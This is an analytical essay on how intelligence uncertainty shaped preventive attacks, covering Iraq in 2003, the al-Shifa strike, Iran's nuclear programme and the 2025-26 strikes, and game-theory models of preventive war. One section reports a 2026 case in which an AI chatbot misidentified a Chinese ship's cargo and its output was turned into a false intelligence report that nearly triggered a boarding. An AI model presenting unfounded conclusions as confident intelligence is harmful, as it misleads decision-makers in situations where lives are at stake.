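UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By mid-February, Hans Blix's team, which looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had carried out more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites. It had found a few empty chemical warheads, and missiles that could fly farther than the UN allowed. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear program. He also said the aluminum tubes were probably not for centrifuges and the Niger documents were not authentic. Blix asked for a few more months, but the invasion began on 20 March.

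The Bush administration invaded anyway, partly because Blix had also reported that Iraq could not account for large amounts of chemical and biological agent, and the administration assumed Iraq was hiding them. It also distrusted the inspectors because the IAEA had missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Vice President Cheney said on television on 16 March 2003 that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had consistently underestimated Saddam.

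As in the hunt for Soviet missile sites, finding nothing proved little if the search had been unlikely to succeed. Suppose an official was 80 percent sure that Iraq had an active program. If inspectors had a 70 percent chance of finding such a program in three months, their failure should have lowered the official's estimate to about 55 percent. If the official thought Iraq was so good at hiding things that the inspectors had only a 10 percent chance, the estimate should have fallen only to about 78 percent. By 2003 many officials held the second view, so they learned almost nothing from three months of inspections.

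Even a 55 percent probability might have been enough for Cheney. According to Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), he said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. At that threshold, inspectors would have had to prove that a program did not exist.

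The administration had also largely made up its mind before the Estimate was written. Colby and Baker (2014), in *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, write that by 2002 the administration was persuaded that Iraq was a major threat and feared Saddam might use his weapons irrationally. By March 2003 it had an army in Kuwait that could not easily wait through the summer.

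### Why Saddam could not prove the weapons were gone

Saddam had destroyed his weapons in a way that left little evidence of their destruction. In 1991, when UN inspections proved more intrusive than he had expected, he ordered Hussein Kamil to destroy the biological stocks secretly. His government also avoided keeping written records, according to PBS (2004). Iraq then denied for four years that it had ever made biological weapons. When it later said truthfully that they were gone, it had few documents to prove it and a record of lying.

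Saddam also had a reason to leave some doubt about whether he had disarmed. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, interviewed his captured ministers and had access to his interrogator. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), part of the group's final report under Charles Duelfer, found that Saddam considered Iran his main enemy. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and that fear of them had kept American forces from going beyond Kuwait in 1991. His main goal was to end UN sanctions, and he wanted to rebuild some of his weapons afterward. He therefore needed the Security Council to believe that he had disarmed while Iran remained unsure. RFE/RL, a US government-funded broadcaster, reported Duelfer's finding that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons.

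Saddam's fear for his own life may explain his obstruction of the inspectors better than his fear of Iran does. By the late 1990s the inspectors were investigating the security services that had hidden the weapons, and those services also protected him from coups and assassination. He could have had both motives, and the evidence for each comes partly from prisoners who expected to be prosecuted. He also had little to gain from full disclosure, since Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had said in 1997 that the United States would not lift sanctions in return for disarmament alone.

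Full cooperation from Iraq in 2003 might have reduced the doubts, but nothing could have removed them. The Iraq Survey Group searched the occupied country for more than a year, with many Iraqi leaders in custody. Its head, Charles Duelfer, still wrote that there was a small possibility that weapons remained, according to the British government's Iraq Inquiry.

### Collection, analysis and political use

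The first failure was in gathering intelligence. The United States had no embassy in Iraq and no source close to Saddam, and depended on exiles, some of whom wanted a war. Britain had a similar problem. A 2004 review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, criticised "over-reliance" on dissident Iraqi sources, according to the Acronym Institute. *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004) reported that important claims from agents in Iraq had to be withdrawn after the war as unreliable.

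Better spies might not have established whether Iraq still had weapons, because only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt work and destroy stocks. The WMD Commission therefore blamed analysts for turning a suspicion into a presumption and then demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons, rather than for suspecting Iraq in the first place. They treated missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment, so no discovery could have counted against their theory. They also failed to tell their readers how little evidence they had. Butler's review also found that British assessors tended to overreact to earlier errors.

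The president's daily briefing made this worse. Its articles were short and had striking headlines, and a series of them from a single source could look like mounting confirmation.

It is harder to establish how far politics distorted the evidence. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier to make its case. According to RFE/RL (2004), the dossier left out warnings about the limits of the intelligence and prominently claimed that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes, a claim Butler said it should not have included. He found that the dossier's language may have made the intelligence seem firmer than it was, but DW's *Report Clears Blair, Assails British Intelligence* (2004) quotes his conclusion that there was no evidence of "deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence".

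The American commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment. But, as Time's *No Holds Barred* noted, it did not examine whether senior officials had exaggerated the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington research institute, objected that without knowing how hard the White House had pushed, nobody could tell whether the commission's recommendations addressed the real cause. The Department of Energy's vote supports that objection, because it shows that an agency could adjust its position without an order.

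An accurate National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002 would have said that Iraq was probably hiding something and that US intelligence agencies had almost no recent evidence of what. Bush might have gone to war anyway. But Congress voted to authorise the war less than two weeks after receiving the Estimate, and some members might have voted differently.

### The factory in Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and killed a watchman. Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. The missile strike was partly retaliatory and partly preventive, because the Clinton administration believed that al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, was trying to get chemical weapons and had links to the factory.

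The case for the attack rested heavily on soil that a CIA agent had collected near the factory. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Even if the result was right, it did not show that the factory had made the chemical or that bin Laden was involved. Officials first said the factory made no medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main producers of them. They also did not know that the businessman Salah Idris had bought it a few months earlier. A chemist working for Idris later tested samples from the site and found no EMPTA. In 1999 the US government released Idris's frozen bank accounts instead of defending the freeze in court.

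Al-Shifa was probably a false positive. The chemist took his samples after the attack, so they cannot prove that the first result was wrong, but the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. It also reported that Clinton and his senior advisers still defended the decision to attack.

A second soil sample might have exposed the weakness in the evidence before the strike, but the decision rule may explain why officials did not insist on one. Sudan could not hit back, and unmanned missiles put no American pilots at risk, so the administration saw little to lose if it was wrong. Sudan suffered most of the harm, losing a major source of medicines.

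### The Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to an American intelligence report. Citing four people familiar with the episode, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air for the operation, which was planned as an interception at sea rather than a strike on a weapons program.

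*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how a special operations analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found that a chatbot had produced the claim, and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

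The analyst had information about the manifest, so the main failure was in interpreting it rather than collecting it. The report's familiar format then made it hard to see how weak its basis was, as the words "multiple sensitive sources" had done for Curveball's claims in 2002. The ship report was easier to check because officials could go back to the material the analyst had used, whereas the Americans could not question Curveball.

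Sailors boarding the ship would also have discovered the mistake by looking at the cargo. An interception therefore depends less on good evidence than an air strike does, since a strike may destroy the proof whether the intelligence was right or wrong. But this ship was Chinese, and boarding it could have led to fighting before anyone opened a container. CNN also reported that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no common standard for checking their output. Its sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

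## Why did the United States and Israel sabotage Iran's nuclear program and later bomb it?

Iran's nuclear program, unlike Iraq's in 2003, was real. Inspectors visited Iran's declared plants and measured its uranium for most of two decades. Governments disagreed about whether Iran's leaders meant to build a bomb. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had stopped working on one, which made it hard for President Bush to justify an air strike. By then the United States and Israel were already trying to sabotage the program. They bombed it in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. At the end of 2026, inspectors knew far less about Iran's uranium than they had before the first air strike.

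### Enrichment and breakout time

About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, and almost all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. One centrifuge separates the two only a little, so engineers connect many in a cascade.

Enriching uranium means removing uranium-238. Ignoring waste, an engineer who starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium must remove about 825 to reach 4 percent uranium-235, roughly the level that power stations use. Removing about 965 gives 20 percent, removing 988 gives 60 percent, and removing just four more gives 90 percent, which is weapons-grade. A country with a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent has therefore done nearly all the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

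Breakout time includes only enrichment. Iran would still have to turn the enriched uranium gas into metal, shape it, and build a device to set it off, so a country with a breakout time of one week may be months away from a usable bomb.

### The 2007 estimate

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013), a case study published by the CIA, notes that Iran did not yet have to declare the plant, because its agreement with the IAEA required this only six months before Iran brought in nuclear material. But inspectors soon found that Iran had processed uranium without reporting it. By 2005 American agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

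The agencies had almost finished a new National Intelligence Estimate in June 2007, with much the same conclusion, when fresh intelligence arrived. Analysts spent months checking it, partly because they feared that Iran had planted it. Stricter rules introduced after the failure over Iraq also required agencies to formally assess the reliability of the sources they supplied. The finished Estimate had 1,500 source notes and an annex on other possible explanations. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, questioned its two main authors for several afternoons, told them to prove their case, and said that they did.

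The White House published the key judgments on 3 December 2007. The first began by stating "with high confidence that in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program".

| Judgment in November 2007 | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iran's military worked on nuclear weapons until autumn 2003 | High |
| Iran halted that work in autumn 2003 | High |
| Iran had not restarted it by mid-2007 | Moderate |
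| Iran was at least keeping the option open | Moderate to high |
| Iran could probably make enough uranium for a bomb at some point in 2010–2015 | Moderate |
| Iran would probably use secret plants to make it | Moderate |

A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work. The definition excluded the declared centrifuges at Natanz, which Iran was still installing. The halt barely changed the forecast of when Iran could have a bomb, because making the uranium would take longer than designing the weapon. Few people outside the government noticed the footnote. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, later suggested that the agencies draw a pie chart of what the president needed to know, with a bigger slice for enrichment than for weaponization.

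Bush had asked the Pentagon to study a strike on Iran that would "stop the bomb clock, at least temporarily", according to *George Bush's memoirs reveal how he considered attacks on Iran and Syria* (2010). Common Dreams' *Warmonger* (2010), an essay hostile to Bush, quotes his complaint in the same memoir that the Estimate "tied my hands on the military side". The Estimate also weakened the campaign for sanctions, although the agencies believed that international pressure was the main reason Iran had stopped. Bush wondered whether the agencies were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake over Iraq that they had underestimated Iran.

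Some critics accepted the finding but disputed its implications. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, pointed out that Iran had stopped the year American troops overthrew Saddam Hussein in neighboring Iraq, so fear of invasion may have mattered more than diplomacy. Others noted that the agencies had taken four years to detect the halt and might be as slow to detect a restart. The agencies themselves were unsure they would notice one quickly. In Israel, JCFA's *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007) explained that a country in Israel's position plans for the worst case and so judges Iran by its capabilities, because outsiders can only guess at its intentions.

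The Estimate has held up well. Senior American intelligence officials repeated its main finding for years. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded from its own investigation that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. The agency found scattered studies after that, but no credible sign of any after 2009.

### Sabotage instead of bombing

David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that Bush had approved a secret cyber operation against Natanz in 2006 and that American and Israeli specialists had built the malware together. Security researchers discovered the malware in 2010 and called it Stuxnet. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

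According to Sanger's sources, the operation was meant to slow enrichment, to make Iranian engineers blame themselves or their equipment for the breakdowns, and to persuade Israel that there was an alternative to an air strike. In 2008 Israel had asked Bush for bombs that could reach the underground halls at Natanz and for permission to fly over Iraq. Bush refused, but his officials briefed the Israelis on the sabotage efforts. He had no good evidence that Iran was building a bomb and was already fighting two wars, but Iran would have more centrifuges the longer he waited. Sabotage could delay the program without starting a third war.

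Most of what outsiders know about the damage from Stuxnet comes from the IAEA's regular counts of centrifuges. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, concluded from these counts that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iranian centrifuges often broke anyway, so Stuxnet may not have caused every failure. But President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

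Estimates of the delay vary. Officials in the Obama administration, which continued the operation, told Sanger that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Security Studies* in 2013 that the effect was much smaller and did not last. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the *RUSI Journal* that year, noted that Iran's output of enriched uranium had kept growing, and suggested that the attack may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers then fixed. The inspectors' figures fit a short delay better than a long one, but nobody can be sure how many centrifuges Iran would have been running if they had all worked.

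A government needs less proof for sabotage than for an open attack because it loses less if it is wrong. If Natanz had been purely civilian, Stuxnet would have broken replaceable machines in a plant that the UN Security Council had already told Iran to shut down. An air strike would have killed people and probably started a war. Under the decision rule, suppose an Iranian bomb would do 100 units of harm. Sabotage that does 2 units of harm and has a 10 percent chance of stopping the program makes sense if the chance that Iran is building a bomb is above 20 percent. For a bombing raid that does 40 units of harm and has a 50 percent chance of stopping the program, that threshold rises to 80 percent. Leaders also don't have to convince a parliament or the Security Council to support a secret operation.

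But sabotage requires better technical intelligence. The attackers needed to know in detail how the Natanz plant worked, even if they did not know what Iran's leaders meant to do with its uranium. The operation also carried some risk, because the software spread to computers in many other countries, which is how researchers found it.

### From the 2015 agreement to 60 percent

In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, under a mountain near Qom. In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to enrich uranium no further than 3.67 percent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and to let inspectors watch its plants closely. American officials calculated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

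Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, objecting that the main limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, and in 2021 it began to restrict inspections. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time. Iran may have wanted a bargaining chip for the talks in Vienna, but the sabotage seems to have brought it closer to weapons-grade uranium.

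### June 2025: what Iran had and what it intended

By 2025 nobody seriously disputed how much uranium Iran had enriched. Just Security's *Why War?* cites inspectors' figures showing that Iran had about 275 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent in February and 409 kilograms in May. The May stock would be enough for nine bombs if enriched further, and Iran was adding roughly one more bomb's worth each month. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in "probably less than one week". On 12 June, for the first time in 20 years, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, because Iran had not explained undeclared nuclear material and activities.

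The dispute was over whether Iran was building a nuclear weapon. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told the Senate that it was not, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons program he suspended in 2003. Israel disagreed. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had given Trump Israel's assessment at the White House on 4 February, and by mid-February American officers had drafted options for an attack. When Netanyahu asked in April for bombs that could reach Fordow, Trump refused because he still hoped for a deal.

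Israel attacked on 13 June. Its military said that Iranian scientists had been secretly developing every component of a bomb and that Iran was close to "the point of no return". When reporters reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said, "I don't care what she said," and that he thought Iran had been very close to having a weapon. Gabbard then said that Iran could produce nuclear weapons "within weeks". Hours later, on 22 June, American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and the large nuclear complex at Isfahan in central Iran.

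Gabbard's two statements can both be true, because the first was about what Iran was doing and the second was about what it could do. But "within weeks" was more alarming than her own agencies' estimate. They thought Iran would need three to six months to enrich the uranium and build a bomb, according to Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026).

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, made the best case against relying on the lack of an order from Khamenei. He told senators that doing so was like watching a football team advance 99 yards to the one-yard line and concluding that it did not intend to score. In 2007, the slow step in building a bomb was enriching uranium, which inspectors could watch. By 2025, Iran had almost finished that step. The remaining work was mostly weaponization, which is much harder to see, and Khamenei could have approved it in a conversation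 that no foreign agency overheard.

But Iran had been close to a bomb for some time. A Pentagon official told Congress in early 2023 that Iran could make enough material for one in about 12 days, yet its leaders let more than two years go by without finishing a weapon. They may have wanted the ability to build a bomb quickly, as a deterrent or something to bargain with, more than the bomb itself.

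*Why War?* argues that American and Israeli analysts reached different conclusions from the same information because they judged Iran's intentions differently. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter an Israeli attack. Israeli intelligence believed that Iran had decided to pursue a bomb to make up for the lost deterrent. This motive is plausible, but it does not show that Iran acted on it.

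Hezbollah's defeat also gave Israel a reason to attack soon, whatever Iran intended, because retaliation would do less damage. Israel expected that advantage to fade because its analysts thought Iran had about 2,500 ballistic missiles and planned to have 8,000 within two years. Under the Begin doctrine, Israel already considered an Iranian bomb intolerable, so its leaders could justify an attack without being sure that Iran had begun to build a bomb.

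Nobody outside the governments involved has been able to check Israel's account of the secret weapons work. In March 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* still described the June strikes as launched without evidence of weaponization. The association campaigns for negotiated arms limits, and Israel may have sources it cannot reveal. But Israel had a strong interest in publishing anything that would persuade doubters.

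### What the bombing destroyed and what inspectors lost

Trump announced the "total obliteration" of Iran's nuclear sites. Within days, someone leaked a report in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts judged, with low confidence, that the bombing had delayed the program by only months. American and Israeli officials quickly gave more optimistic assessments.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. American agencies then estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb, about six months longer than their earlier estimate of three to six months. Trump was close to right about the plants, but Iran kept its uranium and its scientists' knowledge. Much of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told members of Congress that the tunnels were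 too deep for even the largest American conventional bomb, so the attackers concentrated on the entrances.

The attack also ended the inspections that had let the IAEA report Iran's uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then refused to let them back into the bombed sites. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025. Iran's ambassador blamed the attackers (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). Iran's refusal broke its safeguards agreement, but its leaders also had a practical reason to refuse: a list of what had survived would have shown Israel and the United States what to bomb next.

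The strikes therefore made a bomb slower to build but harder to detect, so the longer building time does not by itself give other countries more warning. Suppose in early 2025 Iran would have needed four months to build a bomb, and inspectors would have noticed the missing uranium within two weeks, leaving other governments three and a half months to respond. If Iran now needs ten months, but outsiders discover the work only after eight, those governments have two months. The detection times are invented, and Israel's spies might discover the work much sooner, since Israel knew enough to target at least 14 nuclear scientists at the start of its campaign.

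### The war that began on 28 February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger campaign. Trump said that Iran had "attempted to rebuild their nuclear program" and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, said that Iran was building up missiles and drones so that nobody would dare to stop it from making a bomb. Marco Rubio argued that Israel was about to attack and that Iran would respond by hitting American forces, which was an argument about the timing more than the nuclear program.

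There was little public evidence that Iran was rebuilding its nuclear program. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said on 2 March that his agency did not see "a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons". The next day he told an interviewer that Iran had not been days or weeks from a bomb. The Arms Control Association reported that satellite images showed no sign of activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants, and that it knew of no attempt to dig out the uranium at Isfahan. Iran was still working on a deeply buried site near Natanz known as Pickaxe, and it seemed to be cleaning up some of the bombed sites. On the day of the attack, an American official told reporters that the short-term threat came from Iran's conventional missiles, while the nuclear threat was "ultimately their ambition".

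The claim about missiles that could reach the United States also went further than the intelligence. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency had judged that Iran had no such missiles and might have up to 60 by 2035 if it decided to build them and made a determined effort. American agencies had been too pessimistic in 1999, when they predicted that the United States would probably face an Iranian ICBM by 2015.

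Hegseth's argument about a shield was stronger, because it did not depend on Iran being close to a bomb. If a rival's conventional weapons are growing quickly, an attack that carries acceptable risk this year may be too dangerous in three years, and the rival could then enrich uranium with little to fear. American officials said Iran was making 100 missiles a month. That was a serious rate, but Iran would have needed to make about 230 a month to go from 2,500 missiles to 8,000 in two years, as Israel had predicted in 2025. Most of the missiles and drones Iran fired in June 2025 had also failed to get through.

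Iran soon showed during the war that it had another deterrent. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's oil supply, and caused a global energy crisis. It also attacked targets around the Gulf, including data centers.

Defenders of the war can fairly say that the lack of evidence proved little by then, because Iran would not let inspectors look. Officials who took the worst case seriously could point to Iran's large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which no inspector had seen for eight months. They could also point to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared it the day before Israel attacked in June 2025, but the IAEA did not know exactly where it was. If it was in the tunnels, satellites could not have shown whether it was working. Iran said the June strikes had affected the plant, but nobody could check.

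Yet the opening attacks did not address that danger. Grossi said on 2 March that they had not hit any nuclear facility, and the only exception reported in the following days was damage apparently meant to block access to Natanz. If the missing uranium had been the main reason for the war, the attackers would probably have gone after it first, or at least had a plan to secure it.

Talks were also still going on. American and Iranian negotiators had met three times in February, most recently in Geneva on the 26th, with Oman mediating. Iran reportedly offered to stop enriching for some years, accept broad verification, and not stockpile enriched uranium. After the pause, it wanted to run 30 cascades of advanced centrifuges, enriching up to 20 percent. The Americans reportedly proposed a longer pause, then a token program, with free fuel for Iran's reactors. Oman's foreign minister said a deal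 was within reach, and the two sides had agreed to hold technical meetings the following week. Trump said on the 27th that he was "not happy" with how Iran was negotiating, and the attack began the next day.

Afterwards an American official said Iran had not been serious, arguing that it made no sense for the country to enrich uranium at all. The Arms Control Association agreed that Iran had asked for more centrifuges than it needed, but thought it would have settled for fewer. Nobody can know whether it would have, but another week of talks would have shown more about Iran's position, and there was no sign that Iran could have built a bomb in that time.

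### The position at the end of 2026

The United States and Iran agreed a truce on 7 April. In early May, Reuters reported that American intelligence agencies still believed Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. Their estimate had not changed since the previous summer, partly because the attackers had concentrated on conventional military targets during the two months of war, although Israel had hit several important nuclear sites. The White House replied that the 2025 strikes had obliterated the nuclear facilities, and that the new war had destroyed the defence industry that protected Iran's pursuit of a weapon. Both accounts can be true, because the agencies count from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so the estimate does not shrink as months pass, and the uranium Iran would need was still there.

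Reducing that stock became a main aim of the peace terms. On 17 June, Trump said he had signed an agreement with Iran. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the agreement required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and that Washington would waive sanctions so Iran could sell oil freely. Diluting the uranium means mixing it with less enriched material, so Iran would have to repeat much of the enrichment. Five days later, Vice President JD Vance said Iran would let the inspectors return, according to The Straits Times' *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026).

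By late November, inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that they had stopped all work in Iran when the war began and had resumed only at the Bushehr power station. Bushehr was also the only place they inspected in the autumn quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms of uranium is an estimate for 13 June 2025. The agency cannot say how much of that uranium exists now, in what form, or where, according to *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026).

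The missing enrichment plant at Isfahan also worries the inspectors. Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnel network as much of the uranium, though one senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown. The IAEA wrote in a confidential report of 13 November, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. A small plant would be enough to finish enriching uranium that is already at 60 percent.

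Diplomacy had stalled by then. Vance wrote to the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council to propose direct talks, but Iran's foreign minister said on 31 October that there was no need to meet the Americans at this stage. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vance to domestic issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Vance blamed the war for their party's recent losses in the midterm elections. Trump said he was "totally convinced" the attack had been necessary and that he would "do it again".

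The IAEA's November report also mentioned regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The agency asked for urgent access to count the uranium there, presumably because it fears that Iran is moving some of it to the enrichment plant. The vehicles could equally be clearing rubble or repairing the tunnels, and inspectors would have to go inside to find out.

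## Does uncertainty about a rival make a preventive attack more or less likely?

Inspectors cannot tell whether Iran still keeps its uranium in the tunnels at Isfahan, because they have no access to them. This kind of doubt might restrain a state that fears bombing for nothing, or alarm one that fears missing its last chance to act. Game theorists have reached both conclusions, depending mainly on whether the attacker could still destroy the weapon it fears. If it could, poor information usually makes an attack more likely. If the rival may already have a weapon and could retaliate with it, uncertainty can make an attack less likely. Statistical studies have done little to settle the matter, because there are few past attacks to study and few good measures of what the attackers knew.

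### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that know each other's strength should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may still fail. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later, because no court will enforce the promise once the state is strong enough to break it. Robert Powell later developed this commitment problem into a general account of why wars happen.

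Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year, and only this year and next year matter. The stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today. The war would settle the dispute for both years and cost each side 10 a year, so the stronger state expects 60 a year from fighting now, or 120 in all. Next year the rival will have a new weapon that cuts the stronger state's chance of winning to 20 percent. A war then would be worth only 10 to the stronger state, and the rival would have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the rival gave up the whole 100 this year, waiting would bring the stronger state at most 110, so it attacks.

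If both states kept a promise to continue dividing the prize 70 to 30, the stronger state would get 140 instead of 120, and the rival 60 instead of 40. But the rival would gain by breaking the promise next year, and the stronger state knows it. If the new weapon lowered the stronger state's chance of winning only to 50 percent, the stronger state could get as much as 140 by waiting, and the two could reach a deal without trusting each other.

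The stronger state in this example attacks partly because it knows exactly how far its chances will fall. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states instead estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. The paper finds that the usual models predict too many wars, and that a sudden advantage for one side is less dangerous than they imply. In the example, if the stronger state thought its chance next year was equally likely to be 20 or 60 percent, a war next year would be worth 30 on average. It could get as much as 130 by waiting, so a deal would be possible again. Tests on actual power shifts and wars between states supported the paper's model.

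### When a rival can arm in secret

In Fearon's account, the rising state grows stronger whatever it does, as a country with a fast-growing economy might. Debs and Monteiro (2014) pointed out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons. A government can decide not to invest, and a rival can try to deter it from investing.

In their model, the rising state first chooses whether to start a weapons program, which costs money now and makes it stronger only later. The other state then looks for signs of a program. If it finds none, either there is no program or the rising state has hidden it well. The other state then decides whether to attack before the weapon is ready.

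If the other state could see everything, the rising state would know that arming would bring an attack. It would lose any program it paid for, so it would not arm, and the other state would have no reason to attack. This works only if the threat of attack is believable. In 1964 the United States could see that China was building a bomb but considered an attack too dangerous, so China went ahead and there was still no war.

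A rising state that can arm secretly may hope to finish a weapon before anyone can respond. Its rival knows this and so may attack without proof that the state is arming. Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their main example.

### What better monitoring changes

Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that a rival has started a secret program. In 100 such situations, there would be 40 programs. If monitoring catches half of them, the attacker would find nothing in 80 situations, 60 with no program and 20 with a hidden one, so finding nothing still leaves a 0.25 chance that a program exists. If monitoring catches nine programs in ten, the attacker would find nothing in 64 situations, only 4 of them with a hidden program, and the chance falls to about 0.06.

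Under the decision rule, a strike that does 10 units of harm and has a 0.5 chance of preventing 100 units makes sense if the probability that the rival has a program is above 0.2. The government with poor monitoring should therefore attack and the one with good monitoring should not, even though neither has found evidence of a program. Finding nothing is stronger evidence that no program exists when monitoring is good.

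But the rival takes the monitoring into account when it chooses whether to arm. Suppose it gains 100 from an undetected bomb, loses 5 by running a program, and loses 50 if it is attacked, whether or not it has armed. If monitoring catches nine programs in ten and the other state attacks only when it has proof, the rival loses an average of 40 by arming. It therefore does not arm, and the other state does not attack.

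When monitoring catches only half of all programs, arming brings the rival an average gain of 20, and neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the attacker never struck without proof, the rival would always arm. If the attacker always struck, the rival wouldn't spend money on a program, and the strikes would be pointless. The two sides are in balance when the rival arms a third of the time and the attacker strikes 80% of the time when it has found nothing. The chance of a hidden program is then 0.2, so the attacker does equally well by striking or waiting. Real governments attack far less often than this, partly because they can negotiate and partly because war usually does them more harm than the example assumes. Still, the example shows how poor monitoring can lead to attacks on states that have not armed.

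Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. In the example, a strike that was certain to succeed would lower the attacker's threshold from 0.2 to 0.1. The rival would respond by arming less often, about 18 percent of the time instead of 33. The attacker would still strike after finding nothing, but 90 percent of those strikes would hit a state without a program, up from 80 percent. A country with excellent bombers and poor intelligence is therefore especially likely to attack a state that has no program.

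A response on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argued that weapons inspections can prevent preventive attacks even if they do not find everything. Hiding a program from inspectors is expensive, and a government's promise not to arm is more believable if breaking it would cost a lot. In a numerical example, inspections that raised the cost of a secret program from 5 to 30 would turn the rival's average gain of 20 into a loss of 5, even if the chance of detection stayed the same.

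Because weapons programs take years, a state considering an attack can keep watching and decide later. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016), the observing state waits until the rival seems about to get the bomb. The outcome then depends heavily on luck, because the rival may make a breakthrough before anyone notices, or the observer may wrongly think it has made one. The rival may get the bomb unexpectedly, or there may be a crisis over the program's progress or a mistaken war.

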